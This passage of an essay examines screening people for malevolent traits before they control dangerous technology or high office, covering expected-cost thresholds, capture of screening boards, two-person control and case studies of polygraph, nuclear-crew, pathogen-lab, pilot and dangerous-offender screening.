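Accepting any number of wrongly rejected candidates because one missed case could end civilisation means setting a very low threshold for exclusion. Under the expected-cost rule, if missing a dangerous person is a million times as bad as excluding a harmless one, the board should exclude anyone whose chance of being dangerous is above about one in a million.

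At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a person who passes the example test has a 1 in 4,197 chance of being dangerous, about 240 times the maximum the rule allows. The rule therefore rejects everyone, whatever their test result.

Better evidence could in principle bring a candidate's risk below the threshold. If five tests were each as good as the example test and their errors were independent, a candidate who passed all five would have less than a one in a million chance of being dangerous, and 42% of harmless candidates would pass all five. But tests often share errors. In the earlier example of charming and abrasive candidates, where they do, someone who passes five tests still has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of being dangerous, no lower than after passing one.

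If a screening rule rejects every candidate, that can mean the post should not exist. If no candidate is safe enough to control a technology alone, the sensible response is to divide control of it, limit what it can do, or not build it.

Sometimes, however, somebody will hold the power whatever the board decides. Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. They might have gone ahead anyway, fearing that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. A board that refuses every candidate may likewise leave the power to a rival whom nobody has tested. If that rival has a 5% chance of being dangerous, it would be safer to appoint someone who failed the example test and has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous.

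When the board has to appoint someone, it should choose the candidate with the lowest total risk of causing a catastrophe, whether deliberately or by mistake. Suppose one finalist failed the example test and the other passed. The one who failed is more likely to be dangerous, but by slightly less than half a percentage point. If the one who passed is half a percentage point more likely to blunder into a nuclear war, the one who failed is the safer choice, even if every dangerous person would start a nuclear war deliberately.

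### Tiny probabilities and invented costs

Some people reject expected-loss reasoning when it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, because it would let anyone override every ordinary concern by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome, however unlikely. This objection is weak for a probability such as 1 in 4,197, since people buy insurance against risks of roughly that size, but it is stronger for a threshold of one in a million. By the rule of three, researchers would need to examine about 3 million people without finding a dangerous one to show that a rate is that low, so they could never show it for presidents.

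The cost ratio is an even weaker part of the argument. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the example test should decide appointments only if the ratio is between about 200 and 4,200. No measurement shows whether it falls in that range, so a board can choose a ratio that justifies what it already wants to do.

The ratio can sensibly go only so high, because wrongly excluding someone can be catastrophic too. Suppose that one harmless candidate in 1,000 would prevent a catastrophe that their replacement would not. Excluding a harmless candidate then does, on average, at least a thousandth as much harm as a catastrophe. If every dangerous person causes one equally bad catastrophe, missing one is at most 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, however terrible the catastrophe is. If only a tenth of dangerous people would cause one, the limit falls to 100, and the board should appoint even people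 who fail the test.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is as much a guess as the others. But anyone who thinks a single bad leader could end civilisation should take seriously the possibility that a single good one could save it. Higher stakes increase the harm of wrongly excluding a good leader as well as the harm of missing a bad one.

### Capturing the screeners

A screen that can keep people out of supreme power gives power to whoever controls it. They can label honest rivals as dangerous and also pass a dangerous ally, whom the public may then trust more.

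Even a small risk that a dangerous faction will capture the board and install its own candidate can cancel the benefit of the example test. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the test reduces the chance of appointing a dangerous ruler by about 0.076 percentage points, so the screen does more harm than good if the risk of capture exceeds about 1 in 1,300. At a base rate of 5%, the benefit is larger, and the risk of capture would have to exceed about 1 in 26. The case for a powerful screening board is therefore much better where competition already favours dangerous people, although those people would probably also try hardest to capture it.

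Bostrom raises a related problem with mass surveillance, which might be the only way to prevent attacks if many people could each destroy a city. A government that watched everyone closely enough to do this would have built what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of oppression that a later ruler only has to switch on. The surveillance could therefore make it easier for one person to take control.

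As a safeguard, Bostrom suggests designing the system so that it works only with the permission of several independent parties and shows each decision-maker only the information they need. A screening board could follow the same principle, with separate bodies to choose the test, administer it and hear appeals. Bostrom also argues that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a government from rushing into a more dangerous one during a crisis. That is a reason to design a screen early, but only if its safeguards would remain in place during a crisis.

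### Requiring two people to agree

Requiring two people to agree before anyone can use the technology is an alternative to finding one safe person. If the base rate is q and the two people's traits are independent, the chance that both are dangerous is q². With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance is one in a million without any test, far lower than the 1 in 4,197 chance that a single person who has passed the example test is dangerous.

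But a dangerous person may be able to persuade, deceive or threaten a harmless partner. If this succeeds with probability c, the chance that a dangerous person gets to use the technology is

**q² + 2q(1 − q)c.**

The first term covers pairs in which both people are dangerous. The second covers pairs with one dangerous person, who may be either of the two.

| Who controls the technology | No screen | Everyone has passed the example test |
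|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Two people, no collusion (c = 0) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 17.6 million |
| Two people, c = 1% | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 207,000 |
| Two people, c = 10% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| Two people, c = 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,200 |

Even if a dangerous person wins over a harmless partner one time in ten, two unscreened people are slightly safer than one screened person. If the dangerous person succeeds more than half the time, shared control is worse than sole control, because with two people there are twice as many chances to include a dangerous one. Screening and shared control also work well together. In every row, the test cuts the risk by about three quarters or more.

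The partners' traits may not be independent. A dangerous leader who appoints the second person will look for someone compliant or like-minded. If 30% of the people such a leader would choose are also dangerous, the chance that both partners are dangerous is about 1 in 3,300 instead of 1 in a million, not counting collusion with harmless partners. A shared crisis can also defeat the safeguard. Bostrom notes that during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the coup's leaders at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

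When many people have access, an institution must also decide whether to keep the same pairs together. If 1,000 people work in 500 fixed pairs, the chance that at least one pair consists of two dangerous people is only about 0.05%. But partners who work together for years may become friends and cover for each other. Reshuffling the pairs every day makes that harder, but it also gives dangerous people more chances to meet. Over 250 working days, the chance that two of them work together at least once rises to about 9%, though they would still have to recognise each other and agree to act.

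Unlike a personality test, a second person can also stop someone who is deluded, fanatical or mistaken. This safeguard fails if both partners share an ideology or believe the same false report. Requiring both to agree also makes action harder in general. If the danger lies in failing to act, such as not shutting down a malfunctioning system, either partner can block the action, and the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is about 1 in 500.

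Shared control also depends on being able to restrict access to the necessary materials or equipment. Nobody could enforce it on a person working at home with glass, metal and a battery. For biotechnology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories and amateurs would not own the machines. Dangerous orders could then require approval from two people at the company, even if thousands of customers could place them.

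Althaus and Baumann mention that a jury or a parliament, instead of one person, could give the human feedback that guides an advanced AI system. If 5% of potential members are dangerous and a jury of 12 decides by majority, the chance that at least seven are dangerous is about 1 in 2 million, compared with 1 in 20 for a single person. Choosing the members at random would also avoid any advantage that competition gives to ruthless people, a point Althaus and Baumann make about political office. But the calculation assumes that the members decide independently, and one charming member might win over the other eleven.

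## What past screening programmes show

Nobody has yet run a screen for malevolent traits in candidates for high office. But governments and airlines have spent decades screening other people who could do great harm, including officials who know secrets, nuclear weapons crews, scientists who handle deadly pathogens, pilots and violent offenders.

Anyone judging such a programme needs five numbers: how many people it screened, how many it flagged, how many of those turned out to be dangerous, how many it cleared (at once or on appeal), and how many dangerous people passed. An agency can count the first four, but the fifth may not be known for decades, if ever.

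The Department of Defense's *Annual Polygraph Reports to Congress* for fiscal years 1998 and 2001 come unusually close to giving a full account of polygraph screening for spies and saboteurs.

| | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 7,461 | 8,784 |
| Flagged | 127 (1.7%) | 290 (3.3%) |
| Cleared | 106 | 271 |
| Still under review | 20 | 19 |
| Denied access to secrets | 1 | 0 |
| Passed, but later found to be spies | no figure | no figure |

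### Why the records mislead

An agency cannot observe what the people it excludes would have done. In the central example, 8,394 of 10,000 people pass the test, and two of them, or 1 in 4,197, are dangerous. The agency would see the same proportion of dangerous people in its workforce if the test were worthless and only 1 in 4,197 applicants were dangerous. To distinguish the two cases, it would have to admit some of the people the test flagged and observe them.

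After the US Supreme Court's decision in *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), New York moved 967 patients from institutions for the "criminally insane" to ordinary mental hospitals, even though psychiatrists had considered them too dangerous for such hospitals. Steadman and Cocozza followed the patients and reported in *Careers of the Criminally Insane* (1974) that only 26 of them (2.7%) returned to a secure institution within about four years. Many were middle-aged by then and may have been more dangerous when they were younger, but the psychiatrists had been wrong about most of them.

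Checking only the people who fail a test also makes it look better than it is. If investigators in the central example examine only the people flagged, they can find at most eight dangerous people, all of whom failed the test. Its sensitivity then appears to be 100%, when it is really 80%.

Deterrence doesn't show up in the statistics either. They don't distinguish between a spy who stays away for fear of the test, an honest physicist who takes a job elsewhere, and someone who never thought of spying.

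A screening programme that finds nobody may be useless or successful. In 2001, the Department of Defense tested 8,784 people and denied none of them access. If 1 person in 10,000 was a spy, there is a 42% chance that the group included no spies. If the rate was 1 in 1,000, the group probably included about nine, and the programme had not confirmed any of them by the end of the year.

Agencies have seldom tried to measure the accuracy of their screening programmes. The National Research Council found that the federal agencies using polygraph screening did not collect data in a form suitable for doing so. The CIA's *SECOM Report on Polygraph* describes a survey of cases, mostly from 1980 to 1983, that "makes no pretense of objectivity". The survey was meant to show that the polygraph produces admissions, and it did not address scientific validity. Admissions are useful, but the Council knew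 of no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one.

### Polygraph tests for spies

The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, began polygraph screening in March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the programme started with about 800 people, and Congress then expanded it twice. By 2003 the department's plans could have covered more than 20,000 people.

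Despite the National Research Council's criticism that year, the energy secretary at first proposed to keep the programme, arguing that a failed test led only to an investigation. After criticism from senators of both parties, the department changed its plan, and in 2006 it stopped routinely screening people when there was no specific cause to test them. It expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people over the following year or so.

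As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still follows this approach. Employees with the most sensitive access undergo a counterintelligence evaluation at least every five years, and the department may add a polygraph if the evaluation finds signs of secret foreign ties. It may also test randomly chosen employees, and people who are about to work with another agency that requires a polygraph.

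Testing people after an evaluation has raised suspicion raises the base rate. If 1 in 20 of those people is hiding something serious, a flag from the example test would be right about 21% of the time, compared with 0.5% in the central example. Random tests lack this advantage, and their justification is deterrence. The National Research Council thought that random testing probably deters people better than testing on a predictable schedule.

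Most of what the Pentagon's polygraph examiners learned in 1998 and 2001 was minor. One courier had left classified papers in the trunk of a car during lunch. Another employee had accidentally packed a classified manual with household goods and then kept it. A few cases were serious. In 1998 a National Security Agency employee admitted giving classified information to a spouse whom the employee suspected of working for foreign intelligence, and the case went to the FBI. According to the Department of Defense, earlier interviews and investigations had missed everything these people admitted, so the tests produced new information whether or not the polygraph could detect lies.

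Several real spies have passed polygraph tests. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, passed two while spying (Stars and Stripes, 2025). According to the Deseret News, a draft report by the CIA's inspector general criticised the examiners for passing him in 1986 and 1991 despite signs that he was lying about money. The report also criticised officials for not following up on information about his lavish spending. Bank records and a neighbour's gossip could have exposed him.

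Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior analyst on Cuba, spied for Cuba for 16 years. *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph*, from a site that campaigns against polygraph testing, quotes an investigator on the case as writing that Montes passed a polygraph in March 1994, "seemingly with flying colors". She was arrested more than seven years later. Even then, the government planned to use polygraph tests to check whether she was telling the truth about her spying, according to *Cuban spy passed polygraph at least once* (Johnson, 2002).

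These cases prove that spies can pass a polygraph, but they can't be used to estimate the test's sensitivity. Spies stopped by a polygraph at the start of their careers never become famous, so a list of notorious spies will contain mostly people who passed the test or never took it.

As with the Pentagon's tests, the share of people who fail is a better guide. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, the bureau tested about 700 employees, and fewer than 1% had results it could not resolve. On the National Research Council's bell-curve model, a test that flags 1% of people catches 30% of spies if its AUC is 0.90 and 13% if it is 0.80. With a 13% detection rate, a spy tested three times over a career would have about a 66% chance of passing every test, if the results were independent.

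Correct flags can also cause trouble. The CIA hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 and taught him about its operations in Moscow. In 1983, it abruptly dismissed him after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph examination. Howard grew bitter and apparently betrayed several of those operations to the KGB in 1985. If the CIA had tested him before teaching him about the operations, he would have had little to sell.

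People can remain under suspicion for a long time while their screening results are unresolved. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI took an average of 357 days to settle such results for employees, HSToday reports.

### From spies to leaks

American agencies have used the polygraph more widely since 2025, mainly to look for people who talk to journalists. In February 2025 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, ordered that every polygraph test in the department include a question about unauthorised contact with the media and nonprofit organisations (Bloomberg Government, *Noem Directs Polygraph Use to Target Homeland Security Leaks*, 2025). In April the FBI confirmed that it was testing employees to find leakers (Michigan Public, *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*, 2025). That autumn The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described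 a draft plan for the Pentagon to introduce random tests.

In the summer of 2026, investigators gave polygraph tests to roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, which serves the country's top military officers, according to Loving (2026), *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon issues polygraph tests in hunt for leakers of munition shortages* says the investigators asked about reports that the war with Iran was depleting American munitions.

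A leak investigation has a limited list of suspects, so the base rate is higher than in a screen for spies. If exactly one of 50 people leaked the information, a flag from the example test would be right about 9% of the time, and about eight innocent people would come under suspicion. Someone who tells a reporter about a missile shortage may be breaking the law, but poses a very different kind of risk from a foreign agent. A government can also use the same test against critics.

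The Pentagon has also considered replacing or supplementing the polygraph with AI. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reports that as of July 2026 the Pentagon was preparing tools that estimate trustworthiness from a person's text, voice and face. By October, officials said some of them were not part of the current overhaul of polygraph interviews. Critics told Sternstein that the tools lack scientific support and would compound the polygraph's errors. If the tools respond to the same nervousness as the polygraph, they will flag many of the same honest people.

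### Nuclear weapons crews

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. It begins with a background investigation, a review of medical records and an interview, but most of the screening happens afterwards. Supervisors, doctors and colleagues must report anything that casts doubt on a person's reliability, and a commander can suspend or remove that person at any time.

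The programme removes far more people than polygraph screening does. Herbert Abrams (1991) examined its record in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*. In 1977 commanders removed 4,973 of 118,988 people, or 4.2%. The grounds in that year and two years earlier were:

| Ground for removal | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 1,970 | 1,365 |
| Physical, mental or character problem | 1,219 | 1,289 |
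| Contempt for the law or authority | 722 | 885 |
| Negligence or delinquency | 703 | 828 |
| Court martial or serious conviction | 345 | 350 |
| Alcohol abuse | 169 | 256 |
| **Total** | **5,128** | **4,973** |

By the late 1980s the yearly rate had fallen to about 3%. Either the crews had become more reliable or their commanders had become more lenient, but the totals alone don't show which.

About three-quarters of the removals in 1977 were for conduct or attitude, which other people could observe. Few of these were false positives for the stated reason, because someone removed for taking drugs had usually taken drugs. But hardly any of these people would have misused a nuclear weapon. Even if 1 in 10,000 people in the programme would have misused one, and commanders removed them all, they would make up only about 1 in 400 of those removed.

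The military can accept that ratio because removal normally means a transfer to other duties. The screening is also meant to catch more than saboteurs, since a drunk or careless technician could cause an accident.

Continuing observation works only if the observers report what they see. In 2014, while investigating drug use, the Air Force discovered by accident that about 90 missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating. All of the officers were in the reliability programme, and all had colleagues whose job included reporting such conduct.

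Nobody has ever set off an American nuclear weapon without authorisation. It is impossible to say how much of this is due to the screening programme, because the weapons also have electronic locks and the military requires two people to be present whenever anyone handles them.

### Scientists who handle pathogens

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors filed charges, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

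If the FBI was right about Ivins, his laboratory had missed many warning signs. The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, a group of psychiatrists and other experts, reviewed his medical records and published its report in 2011. It described his decades-long obsession with a college sorority, including break-ins at its houses, and his harassment of a former acquaintance. In 2000 Ivins had told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. The panel concluded that this history should have kept him from getting a security clearance, and that the Army could have learned much of it from treatment records if it had pursued them.

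Ivins also passed a polygraph test about the letters in 2002. According to the Justice Department's summary of the investigation, examiners who reread the charts years later saw signs that he had tried to beat the test. By then Ivins was a suspect, which may have influenced how they read the charts.

The panel's work has the same weakness as psychological profiles of dictators, because its members knew whom the FBI blamed. But planning to poison someone is much rarer than depression or anxiety. Suppose 10,000 scientists have access to dangerous pathogens. Of these, 500 have a serious psychiatric history, ten have a history of break-ins or planned violence, and one, who belongs to both groups, is a future attacker. Investigators would have to examine 500 people to find the attacker from diagnoses alone, but only ten if they looked for a history of break-ins or planned violence.

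The routine check at the time of Ivins's death would have found neither. The FBI searched databases for a few disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal charge or a committal to a mental institution, and Ivins had no such record.

In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, considered whether everyone with access to dangerous pathogens should be covered by a reliability programme like the military's. Its report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, recommended against a new national programme. The board found little evidence that psychological tests could predict who would misuse a pathogen, and feared that heavier screening would drive good scientists out of the field. It preferred to strengthen existing checks and encourage laboratory staff to notice and report worrying behaviour.

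More than 10,000 people in the United States had access to such pathogens at the time, so the board was probably right about tests. But Ivins's case shows a weakness in the board's alternative. Some of the people who noticed his worrying behaviour were therapists with a duty of confidentiality, and nobody at the laboratory connected the warning signs.

### Airline pilots after Germanwings

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

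Lubitz passed the airline group's selection tests in 2008, then had a severe depressive episode during training. Doctors later allowed him to fly again, on condition that the depression did not return. It returned in late 2014. He saw several doctors over the following months, and two weeks before the crash one of them recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Nobody told the airline or the authorities, and Lubitz, who stood to lose his career, kept working.

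In their 2016 final report, the French accident investigators recommended clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality to protect the public, and closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness. They also wanted airlines to set up support groups run by fellow pilots, and to reduce the financial cost of losing a licence, so that sick pilots have less reason to hide their illness.

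Besides support programmes and alcohol testing, European regulators required a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for an airline, under rules that took effect in 2021. The US Federal Aviation Administration asked its own experts whether to require such testing, and they advised against doing so routinely because they saw no convincing evidence that it would improve safety. A test assesses a pilot's mental health on one day, and Lubitz was well when the airline selected him as a trainee.

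Depression is also far too common to be a useful predictor of murder. Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts*, surveyed pilots anonymously, and 12.6% of the 1,848 who answered the depression questions scored above the usual threshold. About 4% reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. If 1 pilot in 100,000 would deliberately crash a plane in a given year, and every such pilot scored above the threshold, airlines that grounded all high scorers would ground 12,600 pilots for each crash they prevented.

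If being flagged led to harsh treatment, pilots would soon stop giving honest answers. Harsh treatment lowers the sensitivity of any test that depends on what people choose to reveal. The French recommendations about support and lost income are partly an attempt to get better information.

After the crash, European regulators also recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. They later left the decision to each airline, and several dropped the rule.

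### Detaining people with dangerous personality disorders

Britain's programme for "dangerous and severe personality disorder" is the closest of the five to a screen for malevolent traits, because it defined the disorder partly by psychopathy scores. It began after Michael Stone, a man with a personality disorder, was convicted in 1998 of murdering a mother and her daughter. Many people believed that doctors had been unable to detain Stone because they considered his disorder untreatable. In 1999 the government proposed a power to detain people whose severe personality disorder made them dangerous, even if they had committed no crime. It estimated that just over 2,000 people in England and Wales met this description, most of them already in prison or secure hospitals.

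In *Detention of people with dangerous severe personality disorders*, Buchanan and Leese (2001) assessed the proposal by reviewing studies on how well clinicians and tests predict violence. They estimated that the authorities would have to detain six people for a year to prevent one of them from acting violently, so about 17% of those detained would have been violent. The programme's own standard was a probability above 50% that a person would commit a seriously harmful offence.

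A low base rate only partly explains the positive predictive value of 17%. If one in ten people in the group would be violent within a year, a test would need a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 to reach 17%, far below the example test's ratio of 5.

Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) got a better result in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour in 73 samples*, which covered 24,827 people. Tools designed to predict violence correctly identified 92% of those who went on to be violent, but they also flagged 64% of those who did not. Of the people rated moderate or high risk, 41% were later violent, so authorities would have to detain about two people to prevent one from being violent. Of those rated low risk, 9% were later violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that nobody should decide on detention or release using these tools alone.

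The improvement from six to two comes from a high base rate, not a more discriminating test. Roughly a third of the people in these samples were later violent, and the tools' likelihood ratio is only about 1.4 (0.92/0.64). At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same tools would flag about 695 harmless people for each dangerous one.

Newer tools are somewhat better. Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, used records of 47,326 Swedish prisoners to build a simple scoring system based on facts such as age, past violence and drug use. It had an AUC of 0.76. At one cut-off, it flagged 67% of the people who committed a violent offence within two years and wrongly flagged 30% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Of those flagged, 37% reoffended violently. That may be accurate enough to decide who gets extra support after release, but it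 would still not meet the British programme's standard for detention.

Parliament never passed the proposed power in its original form. The programme opened about 300 places in high-security prisons and hospitals, mostly for people already serving sentences. Some moved to a hospital unit just as their sentences were ending, which had much the same effect as preventive detention. From 2011 the government replaced the units with a broader system of treatment and supervision for offenders with personality disorders.

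### How far the comparison reaches

The five programmes differ most in what they do with a flag:

| Programme | How common the target is | Main evidence | What a flag leads to | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph screening | Spies: probably well below 1% | A test at intervals | More questions, sometimes a long investigation | Minor admissions; several spies passed |
| Nuclear crews | Unreliable conduct: a few per cent a year | Daily observation | Transfer to other duties | Thousands of removals a year; cheating went unreported |
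| Pathogen scientists | Attackers: one suspected case | A records check | Loss of access | Ivins kept access for years |
| Airline pilots | Deliberate crashes: extremely rare | Medical examinations and what pilots disclose | Grounding and treatment | Lubitz hid a relapse |
| Dangerous offenders | Violence: roughly 10% to 33% | Past offences and clinical assessment | Detention | Most people flagged would not have been violent |

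The programme with the most common target had the harshest response, which is sensible, but the evidence was still too weak to justify it. The nuclear programme's methods are the most defensible because it repeatedly checks for conduct that colleagues can see, and its mistakes do limited damage. It is also the hardest programme to evaluate, because nobody knows whether anyone it removed would have caused a disaster.

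Engineers who run a powerful AI system are in much the same position as a missile crew. They have supervisors and work alongside colleagues, and a company can move one of them to another project without ruining their career. A chief executive is a harder case, because a board of directors can supervise one only if it hears about bad behaviour and the executive can't replace its members.

The comparison is weaker still for rulers, because everyone in these programmes had a superior who could remove them. The reliability programme covers the officers who would launch the missiles, but not the president who would order the launch. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile launch officer, asked how a crew could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him from the course and later discharged him.

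However, most people who reach supreme power once had superiors. They spent years in a party, an army or a company, where others could watch how they treated people who had no power over them. Something like the nuclear programme could still apply to a future ruler during those years, and its records would give a selection board better evidence than a test on the day of the appointment.
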